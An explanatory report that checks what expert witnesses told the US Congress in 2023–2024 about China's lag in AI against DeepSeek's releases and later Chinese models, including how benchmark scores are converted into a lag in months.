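# What witnesses told Congress about China's lag in AI, checked against DeepSeek and later Chinese models

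## What is the AI gap that Congress was asking about?

In 2023 and 2024, committees of the US Congress asked expert witnesses how far Chinese developers of artificial intelligence (AI) trailed American ones. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese technology, gave one of the plainest answers on 19 September 2023. In a written statement to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he repeated a judgement that China "trails years, not months, behind its international competitors" in large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1, and many people took it as proof that Congress had heard bad advice.

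The two events do not necessarily contradict each other. A country can be two years behind in 2023 and a few months behind in 2025, or close in one respect and far behind in another. To check the testimony, a reader first needs to know what the witnesses meant by "behind", and that requires a rough understanding of how these models are made.

### How developers build a language model

At Ding's hearing, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told senators that developers train these models "to fill in the blanks". His remark, in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's printed record, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is a fair summary. A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training software gives the model text with a word missing, usually the next one, and the model assigns a probability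 to each candidate. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more probable. Over an enormous number of repetitions, the parameters come to encode a good deal of grammar, fact and style, because all of these help the model predict the missing word. The developer then refines the model for particular tasks, which engineers call post-training. By early 2026, a growing share of the improvement in models came from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

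Chips matter because every one of those shifts is arithmetic. Engineers use "compute" for the amount of calculation available to train or run a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A single chip doing 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of a leading AI chip in 2023, would take more than 3,000 years to do that many. So developers connect tens of thousands of chips and run them for weeks or months. In June 2023 the investor Shahin Farshchi told a House committee that the most advanced models cost over $100 million to train, according to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing. Developers also need chips after training, to answer users' questions.

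A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is now far behind the frontier.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies instead keep the parameters on their own machines and sell access, so they can decide who uses the model and how. Ding told senators that Chinese developers could not use ChatGPT because of such restrictions. Open weights make it harder to compare countries, because developers in one can build on models released in another. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote in *Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios* (2023), for example, that the Chinese model Yi, from the investor Kai-Fu Lee's company,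 used the architecture of Meta's LLaMA. By November 2025 open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. That figure compares open models with closed ones and is not an estimate of China's lag.

R1 was open-weight, and it was also a reasoning model, which is a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models do better at mathematics but use more compute per question.

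### Why legislators wanted to know

Congress's question about China came up in a debate over whether to pause AI development. In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. The same day, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, objected that China might use the time to advance, Fox News' *Musk's push to halt AI development makes no sense* reported. The next month Rounds raised the objection with three witnesses at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He thought the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us".

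None of the three wanted a pause. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, thought a verifiable international agreement would be "close to impossible". Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir asked what would be different after five months and 29 days.

The same worry applied to ordinary regulation. Any delay from licensing and safety tests might matter if the American lead over China was short. Yet witnesses did not divide over regulation according to how long they thought the lead was. Ding saw a large gap and concluded that claims about regulation letting China race ahead "do not hold water". Dewey Murdick, who then ran CSET, told the House in June 2023 that China was a peer innovator, "never far ahead and never far behind", but he also argued that fear of China should not deter oversight. He reasoned partly that China's leaders were themselves holding language models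 back, for fear of what an uncontrolled chatbot might say about Tiananmen Square.

Hannas and Chang doubted that anybody knew how large the gap was. Colleagues had argued that the United States was far enough ahead to slow down for a while. Hannas and Chang found this reasonable but wanted to know how long it would stay true. They described a "calibration problem", in which how fast the United States should move, and how much risk it should take, depend on how fast China is moving. By their account, the US government had no lasting programme to find out. They asked Congress for a national centre to track foreign technology from public sources.

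Legislators also had to decide whether to keep export controls on chips. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and, with later rules, of the machines that make them. Matheny described these controls to Rounds as a way to "at least delay" China's access to high-performance computing. An estimate of the lag could not settle alone whether to keep them. Supporters could credit a long lag to the controls, while opponents could take it as a sign that China had never been close. A short lag might mean that the rules had failed or that they were too weak. Legislators also needed an estimate of where China would have been without the controls, which is much harder to give. At the September hearing, Senator John Cornyn asked Ding how well export controls and investment rules were slowing "our principal competitor". Ding answered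 about investment and offered no estimate for the chip rules.

### What testimony commits a witness to

Cornyn's exchange followed the usual procedure, which the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) describes. A Senate witness generally files a written statement at least a day ahead, and committees seldom limit its length. At the hearing, the witness gives a short spoken version and then takes questions, often in rounds of five minutes per senator. Senators can send further questions in writing afterwards. The committee must make a transcript or recording public, and it usually prints the hearing with the written statements.

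These rules cover deadlines, speaking time and publication. They do not require a witness who says China is behind to name a measure, give a range or attach a probability. A witness's written and spoken statements can also differ. Ding's written statement included "years, not months", but the spoken opening had only "still a large gap".

Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation, but lying can still be a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that the federal false-statements law covers unsworn statements in a committee's investigations and reviews, and carries a sentence of up to five years in prison. A prosecutor must show that the witness knew the statement was false and meant to deceive. Giving a vague estimate, or an honest one that turns out to be wrong, is not an offence.

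Hannas and Chang's paper is a published statement to senators but not testimony before a committee. They made their case at one of the closed-door "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran in autumn 2023. A schedule that Axios obtained for *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) described the forums as a dialogue between experts "rather than a traditional committee hearing or briefing". At the first, only Schumer and three colleagues could ask questions. VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings* reported that Schumer wanted the experts to talk to one another while senators "just listen". The Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* reported Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that this took away the chance to ask tough questions, sometimes of people under oath.

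Press interviews and articles are looser still, because an editor decides what to print and no legislator can ask follow-up questions. But claims move between these settings. Ding's sentence first appeared in June 2023, in an essay Ding wrote with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, and Ding quoted it to the Senate three months later.

### Five things "behind" can mean

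Most people who ask who is ahead in AI are asking who has the best model. The gap can be measured as a time lag, the months between a leading model's release and the release of the rival's first model with equal measured capability, or as a score gap, the difference in scores between the two countries' best models on the same date. Ding's estimate of "years" was a time lag. His spoken evidence was closer to a score gap, since he said ChatGPT still did better than its Chinese counterparts on tests using Chinese prompts.

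A large lag in chips need not mean an equal lag in models, at least for a while, because laboratories may be able to import or rent better chips than their own country makes. Ding's statement put China's chip industry several generations behind the cutting edge, but research by Ding and Xiao had found 17 Chinese language models that ran on chips from the American company Nvidia, against three on Chinese-made ones. Ding also noted that at the time Chinese groups could still legally use top American chips through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft.

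Another question is how much it costs to reach a given level of performance. That cost tends to fall for everyone as methods improve and followers copy leaders. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, repeated a remark by the White House science director that newcomers could now build a variant of a large model for "pennies on the dollar", possibly thanks to Meta's LLaMA. A company that matches last year's best model for a fraction of the price has done something impressive but may still be a year behind. Much of the excitement about DeepSeek concerned cost, which commentators often confused with capability.

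In original research, the gap is about who invents the methods. At the House Science Committee's hearing on 22 June 2023, later printed as *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the chairman, Frank Lucas, said the gap was narrowing and pointed to a count of AI papers by university. Nine of the top ten universities were in China, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was tenth. Murdick replied later in the session that research is "an easy place to count", and that a country with more than four times the population will produce more of most things. Ding added in a written statement that such rankings tend to rely on journals, while in AI, conference papers may be a better measure of a country's top talent, and the United States led in those. Neither count measures how good a country's best chatbot is.

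The last meaning is how widely AI is used across the economy. Ding called this diffusion and devoted most of the statement to it. Ding argued from economic history that general-purpose technologies such as electricity made countries rich when ordinary firms adopted them, regardless of who had the first breakthrough. By that standard, Ding thought China was weak. One indicator was cloud computing, which American firms adopted at more than double the Chinese rate in 2018.

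Hannas and Chang disagreed with Ding more sharply here than they did about models. They endorsed Kai-Fu Lee's view that building applications on other people's models is something "at which China excels". Hannas likewise told the House Judiciary Committee that China need not be at the leading edge to adapt such models. Senator Marco Rubio similarly said that a government does not need state-of-the-art AI to let AI influence a decision about war. If they are right, a years-long lag in China's best model would be less reassuring than it seems.

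### Timeline

The tone of the hearings changed after R1. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other executives asked for light regulation (Cristiano Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). In June, at a House hearing partly about DeepSeek, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced a bill to stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian models (U.S. Congress transcript, 2025).

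| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; the open letter asks for a six-month pause |
| April 2023 | Rounds asks witnesses whether the United States can afford one |
| June 2023 | *Foreign Affairs* prints "years, not months"; Murdick testifies to the House |
| September 2023 | Schumer's first closed forum; Ding testifies to the Senate |
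| October 2023 | The US government tightens its chip controls |
| December 2023 | Hannas and Chang address a Senate forum |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1, its first reasoning model |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| May–June 2025 | Congress holds hearings on the AI race and on DeepSeek |
| Late 2026 | The strongest public models are still American; the best open-weight ones are Chinese |

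## What did witnesses say about China's lag in 2023 and 2024?

Between April 2023 and February 2024, at least eight experts compared American and Chinese AI in statements to Congress or to a commission that advises it. Most said that the United States was ahead. Only Jeffrey Ding expressed the gap in time, saying "years" without giving a number. Other witnesses used phrases such as "global leader" and "raced ahead", which are hard to check because they could describe a lead of three months or three years.

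### The United States as "global leader"

Jason Matheny, the earliest of the eight witnesses, told the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity on 19 April 2023 that the United States was "currently the global leader in AI". He added that this might change, because China was aiming to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In a footnote to his written statement, he acknowledged that there were "many ways to measure this" and chose Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which had consistently ranked the United States first. The tool scores countries on a mix of national indicators, such as research output and investment, and does not test models, so a country could rank first while a rival had the better chatbot. Still, the footnote is a clearer account of what "leader" meant than most other witnesses gave.

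Matheny repeated the claim to the House Science Committee on 22 June but, according to Hendrix's transcript, he now saw the danger at home. He said a major accident or misuse of AI in the United States "could dissolve our lead", much as nuclear accidents had turned Americans against nuclear power. At the same hearing, Dewey Murdick described China as "never far ahead and never far behind", without specifying a model or period. It is therefore unclear from their testimony whether the two men disagreed.

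Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, testified at a House Armed Services Committee hearing on military AI on 18 July 2023 (*Man and Machine*, 2024). He compared the two countries on algorithms, data and hardware. A year earlier, he said, he would have put the United States ahead in algorithms and China ahead in data, and called hardware "a jump ball", meaning an even contest. Large language models had made him more hopeful. He thought Americans dominated the underlying computer science and chip controls were constraining China's hardware. He also thought China's data advantage might shrink, because the new models learn largely from the open internet and AI systems might one day generate useful training data.

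Kitchen called his point about generated data partly "aspirational", and he introduced the idea that censorship would spoil Chinese data with the words "It is my hope". His scorecard therefore shows a trend in America's favour, but not how far behind China was.

Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, testified alongside Kitchen. His company prepares data for AI developers and the Pentagon. Wang said the United States had "clearly raced ahead" in language models, citing the fact that American laboratories had produced GPT-3, GPT-4 and the transformer, the design both models use. He expected the Chinese government to "squash" much of the technology because nobody could censor it reliably.

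But Wang also described an American lead that had not lasted. Americans invented the techniques of computer vision, which lets software recognise faces and objects. China then built a state-funded industry around facial recognition, and by 2023 Chinese companies and universities dominated the international leaderboards. Given that precedent, it is not obvious why inventing the transformer should have protected the United States for long. Wang's answer was that censorship made the difference. The state wanted facial recognition, so censorship had not held it back.

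Later in the hearing, Representative Nick LaLota asked whether the United States was years ahead of its adversaries, on par with them, or years behind in putting the latest AI into use. Neither Wang nor Kitchen answered in terms of years. Wang said that language models were "a jump ball", and Kitchen, asked for his scorecard, said that the country had a moment to "reassert American dominance".

Wang's two answers are compatible, since one was about who had built the models and the other about who would put them to military use. But someone who read only one of the quotations would get a very different idea of his views. Wang also had a commercial interest, because he was urging Congress to spend more on preparing military data for AI, which is Scale's business.

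### "Years, not months"

Ding's testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023 was mostly about adoption, with about one of its eight pages on language models. Its best-known sentence came from *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), published on 2 June. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* answered an argument that legislators had been hearing all spring. In May, Sam Altman had warned the Senate that regulation might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". The same month, Wang had called the American position "relatively precarious".

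Helen Toner, of CSET, and Jenny Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia University, wrote with Ding that such fears were overblown. To make that case, they only had to show that China was not about to overtake the United States, which may be why they never defined the gap precisely.

The article cited Chinese AI researchers who said that Chinese language models were "at least two or three years behind" the best American ones, and perhaps more. It did not say how many researchers were asked, who they were or which models they had in mind. When Ding quoted the article to the Senate three months later, he used its vaguer phrase, "years, not months".

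Even "two or three years" is ambiguous. It could mean that Chinese models in June 2023 were about as good as American models from 2020 or 2021, roughly the period of GPT-3, or that Chinese developers would need until 2025 or 2026 to match GPT-4. Anyone with access to the models could have tested the first claim that summer, but testing the second would take time.

The article's examples were Chinese products that had disappointed. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-sponsored laboratory, announced WuDao 2.0, with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. *Forbes* covered it enthusiastically, but WuDao combined several models, which inflated the count, and more parameters do not improve a model without matching increases in data and computing power. Baidu, the Chinese search company, launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in 2023 with only recorded examples, and early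 users found that it stumbled on basic arithmetic and translation. These examples are good reasons to distrust publicity, but they do not show how far behind China was, because a product can be worse than its advertising and still be only a few months behind.

Ding said, only in the spoken version of the testimony, that ChatGPT did better than Chinese models on Chinese-language prompts. This came closer to a measurement, because one would expect Chinese models to have the advantage there, but Ding did not name the benchmarks or give the margin. *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears*, the South China Morning Post's report of the hearing, quoted this comparison.

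### Ding's reasons for the gap

Ding told the Senate that Chinese laboratories relied on Western ones "to open up new paradigms". The *Foreign Affairs* article had compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream. If foreign research slowed down, Chinese progress would probably slow too. This is a strong reply to the fear that China would overtake the United States if America regulated AI. It is a weaker argument for a long lag, because a cyclist in a slipstream is close behind the one in front. A laboratory that copies published research trails by at least as long as the copying takes, which could be months or years.

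Ding also cited censorship. Developers cannot foresee everything a language model will write, and their methods for keeping it off a subject are crude. A Chinese company that fears punishment will block too much, which makes its product less useful. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models were not even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Rules in force since January 2023 required companies to "dispel rumors" that their products had spread. Draft rules from April would also have required them to verify the accuracy of their training data.

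These rules made it harder to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, but it is less clear why a ban on discussing Xi Jinping would make a model worse at mathematics or programming. The harshest rule was still a draft when the article appeared.

Ding's least supported reason was a shortage of good Chinese-language training data. Ding gave no figure or source for it, and the *Foreign Affairs* article had not mentioned it. An earlier survey, *Recent Trends in China’s Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), had described efforts to build such data. BAAI, for example, had released a collection with 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English. Chinese text may still have been scarcer or worse than English, but Ding did not say by how much.

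The evidence on chips was better. Ding's example was PanGu-α, a 2021 model that the telecoms company Huawei appeared to have trained with much less computing power than best practice would recommend. According to the survey, Huawei stopped training after 796 petaFLOP/s-days, about a fifth of the 3,650 that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a smaller model. (A petaFLOP/s-day is the work that a machine doing 10^15 operations a second completes in a day.) Alibaba also cut the training of its model PLUG, on 128 Nvidia chips, from a planned 120 days to 35.

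However, both models came out in April 2021, well before the export controls of October 2022, so something other than those rules held them back. Not every Chinese developer ran short of computing power. The server maker Inspur used 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days to train its model Yuan 1.0, slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

### A lead that "should endure"

Ding concluded that "my research suggests" the American lead in AI capabilities "should endure". The advice to "keep calm and avoid overhyping" China was based on this prediction. In June the three authors had added that Chinese AI development "may yet turn a corner". Ding's written statement has no such caveat, though "suggests" and "should" may convey some doubt.

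Ding did not say how long the prediction covered or how large a lead would count, and it is unclear what the lead was in. Ding presented the prediction as following from the whole analysis, which covered adoption as well as invention, and warned at the outset that the testimony had less bearing on military power than on economic growth. If a Chinese company matched the best American model while American firms still used AI more widely than Chinese firms, the United States would have lost its lead in models but might still be ahead by Ding's preferred standard.

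Ding argued partly from history. He told the committee about a 1969 CIA assessment that the technological gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was widening. Most people at the time believed the Soviets were close to overtaking the United States, but the CIA was right. The *Foreign Affairs* article had also cited the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", two supposed Soviet advantages during the Cold War that turned out not to exist. These cases show that Americans have overestimated a rival before, but they all involve the Soviet Union, and a reader needs some independent reason to think that China in 2023 resembled it.

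### A lead that was "tenuous"

William Hannas drew the opposite lesson from history in testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee on 20 September 2023, the day after Ding's appearance. In *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, Hannas (2023) listed the notion that China "will always be behind" among the myths that "die hard". In his summary he wrote of China's "alleged lag" in language models, as if he doubted it. Further on, however, he accepted a "relative lag behind leading US and UK companies" in machine learning, and objected only to treating it as "a perpetual given".

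In December, Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang made the argument to Chuck Schumer's Senate forum, where they called the American lead "tenuous". By then they clearly did not dispute that the lead existed, and they found their colleagues' argument in the *Foreign Affairs* article reasonable. On how long the lead would last, they wrote that "we don't know because we lack the means to know".

Ding and the two CSET analysts, Hannas and Chang, were closer on the size of the gap than their wording suggests. They disagreed over whether it would last, and much of that disagreement came from how they interpreted Chinese developers' heavy reliance on foreign research, which everybody acknowledged. Ding saw this reliance as a weakness, because a country that depends on the leader's discoveries will struggle to overtake it. Hannas and Chang saw it as a method that had worked for decades, allowing China to "beg,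 borrow, and steal" what it needed. A country that can do this avoids the expense of finding out what works and can benefit without being first.

They also doubted that language models were the only kind of AI to watch. Hannas told the House that China had invested in about 30 laboratories and centres for "brain-inspired" AI, which tries to reproduce the brain's processes and may need much less data. Ding's statement does not discuss this work. If it had succeeded, a lag in chatbots would have mattered little. But Hannas's evidence was about institutions, staff and stated ambitions, and he did not point to a system that rivalled GPT-4.

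Both sides thought Congress was badly informed. Ding asked it to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised legislators from 1972 to 1995. Ding expected more balanced estimates of where the two countries stood to correct American alarm. Hannas and Chang proposed a monitoring centre, which they expected to correct American "hubris" instead.

### How one survey served both arguments

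Hannas and Chang cited two studies to support the claim that "the rapid follower is following rapidly". CSET's own study, from July 2022, had identified ten major Chinese efforts towards general AI through language models with tens to hundreds of billions of parameters. They also quoted the finding in Ding and Xiao's survey that the performance of top Chinese models was "not far behind the state of the art" in the West. Ding had also helped to write the conclusion that Hannas and Chang were disputing.

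The survey covered 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, and the finding rested on two kinds of evidence, one of which was model size. Performance tends to improve predictably as models grow, so Ding and Xiao used parameter counts as a rough proxy for it. They wrote that Chinese developers had passed GPT-3's 175 billion parameters within a year of its announcement in May 2020, and named PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0. This is right for PanGu-α, which had 207 billion, but their own table dates Yuan 1.0 to October 2021, about 17 months after GPT-3. They also noted that the race for size had since cooled, because Google's sister company DeepMind had shown with its Chinchilla model that more training data might matter just as much.

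The other evidence was test results. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record in 2021 on SuperGLUE, a collection of English tests of language understanding. NÜWA, a model from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and Peking University, had set records on eight tasks with images and video. Baidu and BAAI reported that their image generators beat OpenAI's DALL-E, after translating the captions. Ding and Xiao warned alongside these results that models that work in different languages are hard to compare, but Hannas and Chang left that warning out of their quotation. Many of the 26 models had been evaluated only on Chinese tests.

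Timing explains much of the apparent contradiction. The newest model in the survey dates from 28 November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. "Not far behind" therefore described the years when GPT-3 was the usual standard of comparison, and "years, not months" was a judgement made after the best American models had improved sharply, so both could be true. Hannas and Chang's text dates the survey to July 2023, after the *Foreign Affairs* article, but their footnote gives the correct date, 21 April, six weeks before the article.

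The jump cannot be the whole explanation, because the article also drew on material from the survey. Both include a deflating account of WuDao 2.0, PanGu-α's shortage of compute, and a BAAI literature review that contained plagiarised passages. Ding and Xiao had found a field whose models scored well on some tests, but whose developers often exaggerated and depended on Nvidia's chips. Someone arguing that America could regulate AI without losing its lead would cite the exaggeration and the dependence, while someone arguing that the lead was fragile would cite the scores.

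By the end of 2023, the survey was weak support for either side, though neither use of it was dishonest. The newest model it covered was a year old when Hannas and Chang cited the survey as a sign of rapid pursuit. The survey also did not estimate the lag in years, so it could not support the *Foreign Affairs* article's figure, which came from conversations.

### Did witnesses in 2024 give numbers?

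On 1 February 2024 Ngor Luong, a senior research analyst at CSET, testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report to it on relations with China. Luong (2024) wrote in *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* that it was "difficult to compare the innovativeness" of Chinese and American AI firms. Luong was more confident about research, writing that China had clearly become "a leader" by publications, citations and participation in top conferences. Ding had told senators the previous September that conference papers still favoured the United States. Both statements can be true, since China could be a leader in research and still trail the United States, but they would have left different impressions. Luong's first recommendation was that policymakers get "accurate, evidence-based assessments"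 of China's technological power.

Three weeks later, at a Pentagon symposium on 22 February, Wang took a different view. This was not testimony, but the Washington Times (2024) reported him as saying that the United States should treat China as "very meaningfully caught up on the technology side". Seven months earlier, he had told the House that America had clearly raced ahead.

Wang's other remarks were milder than "caught up" suggests. He said that companies such as Google and OpenAI were still building the best frontier models, and that he did not think China would surpass the United States. His example of China's progress was the model from Kai-Fu Lee's company, which he called the best open-source model of its size. Comparing models of the same size shows how well developers use a given number of parameters, but this comparison left out the largest American models. Perhaps Wang meant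 that Chinese engineers now knew how to build such systems, even if they had not yet built the best one. He did not estimate the remaining lag in months.

Andrew Moore, a former Google executive then advising the US military's Central Command, went further at the same event. According to The Washington Times, he said China had outperformed America's largest cloud companies in two areas of application. He would not say which areas, so outsiders could not check the claim.

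None of the claims put to legislators included an estimate of the lag in months or even a range of years. The only such range, "two or three years", came from unnamed researchers in a magazine article. The claims below are a selection, as Congress also heard from other people in 2024, including Toner, who Hendrix recorded as appearing before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September.

| Speaker | Date and setting | Claim | Evidence offered | Left undefined |
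|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | 19 April 2023, Senate Armed Services subcommittee | The US is "currently the global leader in AI" | Stanford's ranking of countries | Size of the lead; whether it applies to models |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding | 2 June 2023, *Foreign Affairs* | China trails by "years, not months"; researchers say "at least two or three years" | Conversations with Chinese AI researchers; disappointing products; reliance on foreign research | Which models; whether the years run backward or forward |
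| Murdick | 22 June 2023, House Science Committee | China is "never far ahead and never far behind" | A general judgement | What counts as "far"; in which field |
| Kitchen | 18 July 2023, House Armed Services Committee | The US has "an opportunity to surge ahead" | Scorecard of algorithms, data and hardware | Any distance |
| Wang | 18 July 2023, House Armed Services Committee | The US has "clearly raced ahead" in language models; using them is "a jump ball" | American invention of the transformer and GPT models | How far ahead |
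| Ding | 19 September 2023, Senate Intelligence Committee | "Years, not months"; the US lead "should endure" | The June article; tests with Chinese prompts; chips, censorship and data | How many years; how long the lead lasts; a lead in what |
| Hannas | 20 September 2023, House Judiciary subcommittee | China's lag is not "a perpetual given" | Chinese laboratories; acquisition of foreign technology | Size of the lag; when it might close |
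| Hannas and Chang | 6 December 2023, Senate AI Insight Forum | The US lead is "tenuous" | Ding and Xiao's "not far behind"; CSET's 2022 study | How long the lead would last |
| Luong | 1 February 2024, US-China Commission | Firms are "difficult to compare"; China is "a leader" in AI research | Papers, citations, conferences and patents | How the two countries' models compare |
| Wang | 22 February 2024, Pentagon symposium, in The Washington Times | China has "caught up", though the best frontier models are American | Kai-Fu Lee's open-source model | What "caught up" measures |

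## How can a gap between AI models be stated in months?

To state a gap in months, an evaluator takes a Chinese model, finds the earlier American model that was about equally good, and counts the months between their release dates. Deciding what "equally good" means is usually much harder than finding the dates, and competent evaluators' estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of two or more.

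A lag of this kind looks backward, so it does not predict when China will match today's best American model.

### Time lag and score gap

A score gap compares the two countries' best models on the same date. Converting it into months requires knowing how fast the leader improves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the leading non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4.5 in early 2025, gained about 6 points a year on its capability index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best models overall have gained 14 points a year.

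A follower that is nine months behind at the slower speed has a score gap of 4.5 points. If it then cuts its lag to six months while the leader moves at the faster speed, the score gap grows to 7 points. It would be correct to report either that the follower is catching up, measured in months, or that it is falling further behind, measured in points. If the leader slowed down again, the score gap could shrink while the lag grew.

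The score gap and the time lag also change at different moments. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores about 7.5 points below the best American model then available in Epoch's data. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the score gap grew to nearly 11 points. The time lag grew by only three days, because Kimi still matched the same earlier American models.

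A score gap is the better guide to who would do better in a contest today, but a time lag is more useful for preparing. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute treats the lag as the time cyber defenders have before today's best hacking abilities may become available without safeguards.

### From test results to a date

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 April 2026. A week later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates Chinese models, reported that V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

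CAISI first chose benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method. It reported results on nine of them, in five fields. The table compares V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
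| Software | PortBench (rewriting tools in another programming language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real projects) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
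| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The next step was to turn all these percentages into one scale. CAISI borrowed a technique from educational testing, item response theory, and treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. It assumes that

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), written with the Greek letter sigma, turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance approaches 100% as θ rises further above δ, and 0% as θ falls further below it.

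Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. A task that only strong models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high θ. For V4 Pro, CAISI fitted results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which describes the method more fully, explains that the fit also uses older benchmarks that are not in the table of results.

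CAISI then stretched the scale so that every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The difference is 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore have odds of 12.5 to 1, which is a success rate of about 93%. (In July CAISI gave the scale as a tenfold increase for every 400 points. That makes the odds differ about 14 times, and the success rate is still about 93%.)

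The 12.5-fold difference in odds applies to single tasks, and no row of the table shows a jump from around 50% to 93%. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, V4 Pro got 46% and GPT-5.5 got 79%, which is a little over four times the odds. The gap is smaller across a whole benchmark because benchmarks usually include easy tasks that both models solve and very hard ones that both fail. The formula also simplifies by assuming that GPT-5.5 has the same advantage in odds on every task in every field.

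Once every model has a combined score, the gap can be stated as the time between the releases of two models that score about the same. CAISI found that V4 Pro, released in April, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8 months earlier, in August 2025.

CAISI also drew a trend line for each country and found that the American line tended to lead by roughly the same amount. According to its July report, the lines run through each country's successive record-holders, starting with OpenAI's o1. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, described the result as a widening gap. If they are right, "8 months" is only an average, because the lag between two lines with different slopes depends on when it is measured.

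### Why DeepSeek's own tests gave two months

DeepSeek published its own results with V4 Pro. CAISI read them as showing that the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the model marginally below GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and estimated a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months", not two. The Council on Foreign Relations noted in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the same report compared V4's reasoning and its work as an agent with models from roughly six months earlier. Estimates based on DeepSeek's own report therefore ranged from two to six months, before considering anyone else's test results.

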